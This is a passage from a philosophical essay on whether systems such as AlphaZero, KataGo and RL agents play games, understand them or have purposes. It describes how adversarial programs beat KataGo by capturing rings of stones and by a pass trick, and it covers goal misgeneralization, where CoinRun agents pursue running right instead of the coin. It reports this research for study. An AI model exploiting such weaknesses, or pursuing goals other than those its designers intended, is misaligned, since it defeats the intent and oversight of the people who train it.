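|---|---|---|
| Rules, including who has won | People | People |
| Form in which the network receives the board | People | People |
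| Search and training methods | People | People |
| First idea of what a good move is | Millions of moves from human games | None |
| Later improvement | Self-play | Self-play |

The format of AlphaZero's input gives the network information about the game. For chess, the input is a stack of 8 × 8 grids. Twelve of them show where each side's king, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns stand. Others show whose turn it is, who may still castle, and whether the position has occurred before. The full stack covers the positions from the last eight turns and contains 119 grids. The network therefore has to learn what a bishop is worth and when repeating a position helps, but it doesn't have to discover that there are bishops or that repetition matters.

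Even so, AlphaGo Zero learned much of how it plays. It beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 in 2017, and according to its developers it took three days and 4.9 million games of self-play to reach the strength of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. It learned from which games it had won, without a person telling it which moves were good.

That win signal sets the program's aim, much as the sign of its scores did for Deep Blue. People can also change the rules. Former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik proposed several small changes to chess, and DeepMind used AlphaZero to test them. Nothing in the program marks such a game as a variant of chess.

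AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network's input grids were too small for a Go board. So no network played all three games, and none had to represent which game it was playing. By contrast, someone who plays both chess and Go has to know which one they are playing.

### Lyre's three kinds of grounding

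Lyre does not think that Deep Blue really played chess. He compares it to "blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. He finds AlphaGo a harder case because it learned for itself.

The comparison is unfair to Deep Blue, which worked out most of its replies during the game rather than looking them up. AlphaZero also searches a tree of moves, though a much smaller one. The real difference is where their evaluations came from. Lyre later grants that the chess pieces had some meaning for Deep Blue, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it did not play chess.

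Lyre approaches the question of what AlphaGo's inputs mean to it through another DeepMind program, which learned the video game Breakout. A person sees a bat, a ball and a wall of bricks on the screen. The program had never encountered a bat or a ball, and received only changing patterns of pixels. It still learned to drill a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it, where it knocks out many bricks at once. Lyre thinks the program's unfamiliarity with bats and balls doesn't settle whether anything in the game means something to it, because there is more than one kind of grounding.

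**Functional grounding** comes from a token's role under the rules. AlphaGo's states can acquire this kind of meaning by tracking what stones do in the game, and Lyre concludes that AlphaGo has functional grounding. He sets aside Kripke's doubts about whether any finite history can fix a rule, because the programmers gave the machine the rules of Go unambiguously.

**Referential grounding** connects a symbol to something in the world. AlphaGo has no such connection, but Lyre argues that this doesn't matter inside the game, because a Go stone does not stand for any other object that a player would have to identify. For the same reason, a chess program might understand rooks without understanding anything else.

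A player's *representation* of a stone does refer to the stone, but meeting this objection requires less of AlphaGo than it seems to. People play Go on screens and by post, and two strong players could play without a board by calling out coordinates. Their thoughts have to track the state of the game, which any set of tokens that follows the rules can encode. A player who has never touched a stone is therefore not missing any part of Go.

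**Social grounding** comes from taking part in a shared practice. Lyre takes this idea from Wittgenstein, who held that rules become apparent only in public use. Wittgenstein imagines a god creating a country in the middle of a wilderness that exists for only two minutes and exactly reproduces part of England, with everything going on there. One inhabitant does just what an English mathematician is doing in the middle of a calculation. Wittgenstein asks whether this man is calculating, and whether we could imagine a past and a future for the two minutes that would make us call the process something else.

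Lyre takes the answer to be that the two-minute man does not calculate, because he belongs to no practice of mathematics. A game without a public practice would likewise have no rules, since nobody could correct a player who broke them. By this standard, AlphaGo does not play Go. Lyre calls Wittgenstein's view radical and controversial, so this conclusion concerns only one condition. He also thinks grounding comes in degrees, and his overall position is that AlphaGo and its successors have only functional grounding.

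This seems too harsh on AlphaGo, even if one accepts the social condition. Lyre allows that translation programs have a rudimentary, indirect social grounding because they learn from texts written by people who share a language. AlphaGo began by learning from millions of moves by people who shared the practice of Go, so it should count as grounded in the same way. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned without human games, would not. But it would be odd if AlphaGo really played Go and AlphaGo Zero, which beat it 100–0, did not.

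Unlike the two-minute man, AlphaGo also had a past, which included Go and little else. It played Lee Sedol in public, under rules both sides accepted, and an illegal move would have had consequences. Wittgenstein's questions are most troubling when there is no history to settle what someone is doing, so they are less troubling for AlphaGo.

### A child with a rule book

Suppose a child finds a rule book for Go, makes a board and plays both sides for years. She never meets another player or hears that there are any. Most people would say that she plays Go, even if they knew she had only ever played alone. If they are right, someone can play Go without taking part in the shared practice.

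A follower of Wittgenstein can answer that the child is less isolated than she looks, because other people wrote the book and taught her to read it, and she already knew what a game was. But AlphaZero's rules also came from people who knew Go, so a connection this indirect would not exclude the program. We can remove the connection by supposing that someone alone on an island invents a game whose rules happen to match those of Go. Kripke, in his book on Wittgenstein, allowed that people can count a solitary islander as following rules by applying their own community's standards to him. People can apply the same standards to a program.

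The child does differ from AlphaZero in what happens if a rule is wrong. Suppose she misreads the book and treats stones that touch diagonally as one group. She is making a mistake by her own standard, because she means to play the game in the book, and she can correct herself by rereading the page. If a programmer made the same error in AlphaZero's code, the program would learn the altered game thoroughly. It would have no book to check, and nothing in it would count as having meant to play Go.

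The child therefore has her own reason for treating some moves as wrong, and it doesn't depend on other people. Lyre's third condition seems to locate this kind of standard in the wrong place. A community is one way to hold a player to the rules, but AlphaZero lacks any way to hold itself to them. Its moves are legal because the software around the network permits no others. AlphaZero can still play Go without holding itself to the rules, but this lack is a reason to doubt that it knows it is playing Go.

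### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

Lyre suggested that analyzing a network's inner layers could show whether it had acquired concepts with a functional role. McGrath and colleagues, including Kramnik, did this for chess. They used probes, which are simple formulas trained to extract a given fact from a network's internal activity.

The researchers collected concepts that a computer can calculate from a chess position. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and included king safety, threats and the total score. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player has two bishops or faces a threat of mate. They then ran AlphaZero's network on positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each main layer produced for each position.

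Each probe multiplies those numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. A penalty on large weights forces most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer and can do little computing of its own. The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested the ones for graded concepts on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

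For graded concepts they report r², which is 1 if the probe predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Early in training, a probe on the tenth layer could hardly predict Stockfish's total score, but after 64,000 of the million training steps its r² was above 0.75. Probes also became able to detect threats of mate, more accurately in later layers, which suggests that the network takes into account what its opponent could do next. Probes predicted other concepts, including several about pawns, poorly or not at all.

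A successful probe may only show that the fact was easy to calculate from the input. The number of each side's pieces, for example, can be read from the grids before the network processes them. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes directly on the input, and found that many concepts were easier to read from the inner layers. Everything the network computes about the position is already implied by the board, but the network puts that information into a form that a simple formula can use.

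Even some of the probes' mistakes made sense. The researchers looked at the most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's score. In all twelve that were too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because its search follows exchanges of pieces to the end, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account.

A probe shows that a pattern of activity correlates with a concept, but not that the network uses the concept. The pattern might also track something else that usually accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both problems and explain why it is hard to vary one concept at a time. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

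One way round this is to change the network's activity directly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did so in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, using 100 chess puzzles for each strategic idea. They found the direction in the network's activity that corresponded to an idea, such as vacating a square, and pushed the activity a little further in that direction. The network then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, and it improved most with the directions that had best distinguished their ideas in earlier tests. This is much better evidence than a probe alone that these states have a role in choosing moves.

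A state that varies with a feature of the game and helps to choose suitable moves has most of what functional grounding requires. Searle would say that the state is still syntax that researchers have labelled "king safety". But they could not have chosen just any label, since a probe with the wrong one would fail on new positions. If king safety is only a matter of what pieces can do under the rules, it is hard to say what meaning the state lacks *within* chess.

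### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people might lack. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with several inferior ones, and looked for a direction in the network's activity along which every position in the preferred line scored at least as high as its counterpart in the others. They treated the simplest such direction as a candidate concept.

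Many candidate concepts were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They first tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applied, and compared the results with teaching from random positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also rejected concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

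Four leading grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally they attempted new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
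| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, provoking a pawn advance that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back. In some continuations this allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better.

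Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. With so few players and puzzles, differences in puzzle difficulty could have a large effect on the results, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Student networks had studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but no grandmasters did. The results suggest that AlphaZero's concepts can be taught, but they are weak evidence about any particular concept.

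A book of puzzles can also teach a grandmaster something without understanding chess, but its ideas come from its author. If AlphaZero's plans contain new ideas about chess, no person had those ideas first and put them into the program, so it is difficult to treat all of the plans' content as derived in the way that a road sign's is. People chose the rules and the aim, and grandmasters can interpret the plans, but the plans worked against opponents before anyone had interpreted them.

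### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a ring of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program played against a fixed copy and could run its network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not change the network.

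The attacking program found an odd strategy. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a large ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human player. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily.

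People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Playing online without computer help, the researcher won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the trick to beat several more leading programs.

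### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers began to repair the program in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games when the same network examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

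Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further repairs. In the first, they repeated a cycle nine times, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the result. In the second, they replaced KataGo's network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If KataGo overlooked rings because it worked from neighbourhoods, the transformer should have done better, but ring attacks beat it too.

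The table lists some of the results for attacks on rings. The attackers differ from row to row, so the percentages do not measure steady progress or decline:

| Target | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

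A new attacker that had never played the versions from the first eight rounds also beat the final one in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move. It needed less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defence. The repairs helped against attacks the network had already faced and made new ones less reliable. But the rings in the new attacks differed mainly in size, position and the shape of the stones inside, and Tseng and colleagues say people find them all about equally easy to handle.

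They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may settle on a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in those games. If neither copy seeks out rings, neither learns that the method fails on them.

### A gap in skill or a lack of understanding

There is a good case that these losses show a lack of understanding. A group dies when it has no empty points beside it, whatever its shape, and a beginner who understands this can apply it to a shape they have never seen. KataGo learned to defend one kind of ring-shaped group and then lost a slightly larger one. If a pupil could add 17 and 25 but not 18 and 25, we would suspect that they had memorised sums.

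We can diagnose KataGo's error more precisely by comparing it with the frog that snaps at pellets. Suppose some state in KataGo's network usually occurs when a group is safe. The state might mean "this group is safe", in which case it misrepresents the ring, or it might mean "this group looks like those that survived in training", in which case it is correct about the ring and the program is wrong to rely on it. The two readings agree in nearly all ordinary games, so testing a probe on such games could not distinguish them. The probes in AlphaZero's chess network have the same limitation, because the researchers tested them on positions from human games and not on positions designed to mislead.

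Tseng and colleagues may go too far in concluding that the programs fail to represent ring shapes at all. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity in two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and the other with the ring still open. A few parts of the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions. So the network represents something about the ring, and its error may lie in how it uses this information.

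The opposing case is that every player has weaknesses, and KataGo's are easy to exploit for reasons unrelated to understanding. Its network does not change between games, so it cannot learn from a defeat. A professional who lost a ring of stones once would probably not lose another the same way. If someone could copy a grandmaster, erase the copy's memory after every game and practise against it for years, they might well find a trick that worked nearly every time.

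This comparison explains why the attack keeps working, but not why the mistake is so elementary. One would expect a trick that beats a grandmaster to be too subtle for a novice to see at once what had gone wrong. KataGo probably has a real but patchy grasp of when groups are safe. It judges correctly in an enormous range of positions it has never seen, which memorising could not explain, but its judgement does not follow from the rule of capture as a person's does.

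KataGo's search applies the rule of capture correctly whenever it tries out a capture, because people wrote the rule into the code. The network's estimate of who is winning comes from training and can conflict with what the rule implies. A longer search reduces the conflict because it reaches more actual captures, but searching 10 million positions did not eliminate it. A defender of the systems reply who says that the whole program understands Go has to accept that one part of it applies the rule correctly while another part regularly fails to account for the rule's consequences.

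Wang and colleagues also found a simpler trick that raises the question of which game KataGo is playing. A game of Go ends when both players pass. People normally agree to remove stones that could not have escaped capture before counting. The rules that KataGo was trained under leave such stones on the board, so a few of them can keep a large territory from being counted. The researchers' first attacking program scattered stones in KataGo's territory and waited for it to pass. When KataGo played without search, this worked in 99.9 per cent of games.

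Passing was a mistake because KataGo had been rewarded in training, and was scored in the match, under rules that differ from the usual human way of counting. By the human count it would probably have won many of these games, and one could say that it was playing Go as people play it. Like the counter's registering a sleeve, the passes are errors only relative to a task, and so are the lost rings. A lamp strip that lost a ring of white lights would not have made a mistake, so anyone who cites these defeats against KataGo has already accepted that it was playing Go.

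## A trained agent that pursues a goal its designers did not intend

When KataGo lost a ring of stones, it still seemed to be trying to win. Some trained programs fail differently, keeping their skill in a new setting but using it for something nobody wanted. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and they call it goal misgeneralisation. Their agents are small and old by current standards, but their behaviour clearly raises the question of whether a purpose can belong to the system itself.

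The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. The best-known agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching the coin ended the level.

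The agent was a neural network whose only input was the pixels on the screen. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies.

An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so counting coins can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes a trained agent that got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent ran past coins and jumped against the right-hand wall, and its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

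Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games:

| Game | Source of reward in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with two objects | A yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials |
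| Keys and chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

Choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in the training distinguished the two. The keys are different because only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up one key, so half the keys in the test were useless. The agent collected them anyway, and sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

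### Why training allows the wrong goal

The obvious remedy is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

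*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such levels might not be enough. Suppose a mouse can score between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Real training never reaches the best possible average exactly, and if it stops within 0.02 of that average, it may produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. This can happen whenever the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner is no larger than the shortfall in average score that training tolerates. The result shows that training could produce the wrong goal but doesn't show that it is likely to.

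Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy based on regret, the difference between an agent's score and the best possible score in the same maze. A second program searches for mazes where the agent's regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese, this program keeps moving the cheese away from the corner, and the average loss can rise from 0.01 to as much as 1. The researchers prove that an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret will also do well when the setting changes. In their experiments, existing methods of this type resisted the effect better than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, which designers may never have thought about.

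The designers' wish for the agent to seek coins or cheese does not affect the agent until some training level rewards reaching the object differently from reaching its usual location.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents come to prefer when their training does not determine the preference. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then gave most of the agents a second stage of training with a new object. Finally, they tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. No agent had previously had to choose between two objects.

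The agent's choices were fairly consistent, rather than random or simply in favour of the latest goal. Brown and Young gave each object a score, with the probability of choosing one object over another depending on the difference between their scores. If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the agent picks the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and the first over the third 88 per cent of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

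Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape tended to matter more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so the outcome seems to depend on details that nobody chose with the agent's goals in mind. Brown and Young could also predict much of an agent's behaviour from its training history, using a model with only a few variables. The preferences therefore follow regular patterns that the designers did not intend. But this regularity does not show that the agent wants anything, because a compass needle between two magnets also turns consistently towards the stronger one without wanting to.

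### Running right as a goal or as a summary

If the CoinRun agent's goal was to run right, then a system's goal can differ from the one its designers intended. A sceptic will answer that the agent has no goal, and that "run right" is only an observer's summary of what it did.

The summary of the agent's goal can at least be tested and found wrong. "Run to the wall" fitted the first results as well as "run right" did, because every level ended in a wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it reached it. "Run right" was therefore the better description. The researchers could not have settled this by choosing a different label, although they could settle the choice between AND and OR that way.

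The same experiment makes it harder to say that the agent had a single goal. Its network, like AlphaZero's, had two outputs, an "actor" that chose moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. If the critic's estimate were the agent's goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

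The critic is the part of this network that comes closest to representing what is worth reaching, but in this type of training it only helps to adjust the actor. After training, the actor chooses moves without it, so the CoinRun agent may run right without anything inside it that represents being on the right as its aim. AlphaZero, by contrast, uses its value estimates to guide its search during the game.

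A clockwork car also runs to the right, but it stops at the first obstacle, whereas the agent jumps over a saw and carries on. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test based on this difference. It compares two explanations of a path: either the system is heading for some place, or it is a device with a fixed reaction to whatever is in front of it. In a grid of 20 by 20 squares, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a remembered route.

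The paths in this test came from simple rules that the researchers wrote, not from trained agents. This was reasonable for checking that the test worked, but it means that a few lines of code for finding the shortest path to a square can pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a system's purpose is its own.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. Their score measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

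1. Suppose that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes, and choose the error rate that predicts its behaviour best. Here that means predicting the cheese with a probability of 0.8.
2. Take the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Subtract the result for random guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

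The same method applies to a one-step version of CoinRun. Suppose the agent stands in the middle and always goes right:

| Where the coin is | Score for "wants the coin" | Score for "wants to be on the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the right, as in training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On the left or right equally often | 0 | 0.69 |

The two goals have indistinguishable scores in the training levels but clearly different scores in the test levels. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal may be recognised by whether it predicts behaviour across many settings, since a spurious goal predicts it in only one.

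The score has several limits. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also gets 0.69, because fleeing is just as predictable as approaching, though one could give the score a minus sign in that case. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing those actions, so the score is informative only if someone chooses a sensible outcome to measure. If they leave out the outcome the system actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, which may take too long for large systems.

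Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat it now or just have it. One can always make a goal more specific in a way that fits everything the mouse has done so far, much as quus fits everything the small calculator does. They think the score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue similarly that any measurement of agency depends on the frame of reference.

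Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. It did no better than chance. They think this suggests that very different weights can serve the same goal, though they acknowledge that the classifier itself may have caused the failure. Probing AlphaZero was an easier problem because it used the activity of one network on known positions.

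These arguments show that calling the agent "goal-directed" is incomplete unless we specify the goal. The answer still isn't a matter of taste, because once we ask about the coin and the right-hand end, the agent's behaviour determines both scores. A more serious problem is that a reliable thermostat also scores 0.69 for each choice between heating and not heating, if the goal is a room at the right temperature. The score measures how well a purpose explains behaviour, so we can't use it to tell whose purpose it is.

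### Training as a source of purpose

Patrick Butlin looks to the agent's history to determine its purpose. Teleological theories hold that natural selection can give an organ a function, and Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that learning from feedback can do the same for parts of a trained network. Training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others, so a combination that survives is there because of what it does, whether or not a designer thought of it.

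But something can have a function without pursuing a goal, as a heart does. Butlin's artificial example is AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and was trained by comparing its answers with the correct labels. It seems to meet Dretske's conditions for acting on a thought, since it learned to respond to pictures of pandas through internal states that indicate pandas. Butlin thinks this shows that the conditions are too weak. AlexNet's answers don't affect which picture comes next, so the network has no opportunity to do one thing for the sake of another.

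A reinforcement learner does have that opportunity. Butlin explains this with Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action towards the immediate reward plus a discounted share of the highest estimate for any next action. Suppose the reward for reaching the coin is 10 and the discount is 0.9. The estimate for the step that reaches the coin moves towards 10. The step before it brings no immediate reward, but its estimate moves towards 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the estimate for the step before that moves towards 8.1. The system comes to take early steps because of what they lead to. The method used to train the CoinRun agent differs in detail but also gives early moves credit for later rewards.

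For Butlin, to have a goal and be an agent is to have learned to produce outputs because they contribute to reward over a whole series of actions. Suppose an engineer trains a second network to copy the CoinRun agent's moves, in the way AlexNet learned its labels. The copy would behave identically and get the same score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but Butlin would deny that it has a goal, because he thinks being an agent depends on a system's history as well as on what it can do now. His later paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) adds that systems which use a model to search ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. AlphaZero seems to qualify, but the CoinRun agent does not, because it does not search.

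Butlin's account implies that the CoinRun agent never had a goal that differed from its designers' intention. Running right survived training because it led to reward, and the reward came from coins. On this account, that history made the agent's goal the reward that coins provided, so "run right" describes how the agent failed by its own standard when it ran past a coin.

The account still allows such a difference in other cases. If a programmer had meant to reward the agent for collecting coins but had mistakenly rewarded it for touching the wall, training would have given it the goal of touching the wall. On this account, the goal depends on the feedback the system received, even if nobody intended that feedback. This assumes a close link between goals and reward, which not everyone accepts. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call it a dogma that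 all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward.

Langosco and colleagues draw a comparison with evolution that supports the opposite conclusion. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people care more about things like food and love. We would not say that someone who enjoys sugar and wants no children has misunderstood their own goals. If training shaped the CoinRun agent as evolution shaped people, running right is like the taste for sugar. Its function is to lead to coins, but the agent pursues running right itself.

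So the answer depends on whether training resembles the evolution of a species or the learning of one animal. Evolution seems the closer comparison for an agent whose network no longer changes, because such an agent cannot learn from missing the coin, whereas an animal that kept finding its feeding place empty would eventually look elsewhere. But the comparison with a person also makes it more doubtful that the agent has much of a goal, since someone who likes sugar can enjoy it, miss it or give it up for the sake of their teeth, while the agent only runs.

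### Having something at stake

In a 1979 article on understanding language, Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". Many stories make sense only to someone who knows what it is to be ashamed or to have something to lose, and he thought that only a being that cares about who it is can care about such things. He later argued, along similar lines, that a real chess player refuses to accept a bishop suddenly moving like a rook, because allowing such moves would destroy the game.

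The CoinRun agent gives no sign of caring in this sense. When it misses a coin, it keeps jumping against the wall. Its character "dies" when it touches an enemy, but the network is unharmed and starts the next level as before. Low reward in training changes the network's weights, but it is hard to see why this would be bad for the network, since the new weights are no more damaged than the old ones.

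The philosopher Mark Bickhard tried to explain in physical terms how something could be good or bad for a system. A stone persists without doing anything, but a candle flame persists only through its own activity. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. A bacterium also adjusts its activity to its circumstances. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it is getting more concentrated, and otherwise tumbles to change direction. For Bickhard, an activity has a function if it helps to keep such a system going. If the bacterium swims towards a sweetener that does not feed it, something has gone wrong for the bacterium, whether or not any observer has a use for it.

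This gives a clear reason to treat the CoinRun agent differently. The network persists because it is stored on a disk, whether the agent runs right or left.

Bishop and Nasuto draw on Bickhard and on their own earlier work on metabolism, the chemical activity by which living things rebuild themselves. They argue that no account of the mechanism behind a computation, however detailed, shows that the computation's states matter to the system. Living material alone may not make them matter. Researchers at the University of Reading, including Nasuto, built a robot steered by rat neurons growing in a dish. The laboratory fed the neurons whether or not the robot hit a wall, so if Bickhard is right, avoiding walls was not a purpose of the neurons.

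### Would a machine that maintained itself have purposes?

Functionalists, who hold that mental states are defined by what they do, can reply that this sets the wrong condition. People often have aims that do nothing for their survival. A hunger striker's aim works against it, yet few aims are more clearly a person's own. Bickhard could answer that only a creature with needs could have become a hunger striker. That may be true, but it does not show that every system must acquire its aims the same way.

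The comparison between the flame and the bacterium also supports functionalism. Both keep themselves going, but the bacterium seems to have purposes because it detects conditions and adjusts its behaviour to them, and a machine could be functionally organised to do the same. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, and applies this definition to both natural and artificial systems. AlphaZero's search does something like this within the game. The bacterium probably would not qualify, so this reply excludes some of the cases that made self-maintenance attractive.

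A functionalist also needs to explain what it is for something to matter to a system, and even by a functionalist's standards, the CoinRun agent is a poor candidate. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* starts from the idea that experiences which feel good or bad represent things as worth obtaining or avoiding. Leaving aside whether the network is conscious, the critic's high estimate near the wall might look like a simple version of this, but the actor ran straight through the wall and away from the place with the highest estimate.

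A machine that had to keep itself going would come closer to meeting Bickhard's demand. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but if it fails to get there, it stops on the carpet and works as before once someone plugs it in. A bacterium that runs out of energy begins to fall apart, and nobody can restart it. The robot that guards Dennett's sleeper would be closer to the bacterium than the vacuum cleaner is, since it has to find its own fuel for centuries, but its metal frame would survive a long time without any. To meet the demand fully, a machine would have to be made of parts that decay and that it constantly repairs or replaces, so that it would cease to exist if it stopped.

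Bickhard's argument does not require such a machine to be made of living cells, and Bishop and Nasuto leave open the possibility of artificial consciousness. If someone built such a machine, it would be hard to deny that finding energy was its own purpose, at least in the sense that finding sugar is the bacterium's. A simulated creature that "starves" in a computer game would not meet the requirement, because the computer running the game is in no danger.

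This would still not make chess the machine's purpose. If it paid for its electricity and spare parts by winning chess tournaments, losing would be bad for the machine itself, which was never true of Deep Blue. But it would have the same reason to clean floors if cleaning paid better. Haugeland would want to know whether the machine cared about the game and not only about the prize. The same question applies to a professional player who lives on prize money.

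## Robots that agree on names for what they see

A chess program may not need contact with anything outside the game, because the rules fully define a rook. But a program could store a thousand correct statements about bottles and still be unable to pick a bottle out of a row of jars, and Harnad's dictionary example suggests that more statements of the same kind would not help. An obvious remedy is to give the program a camera and a way to act on what it sees.

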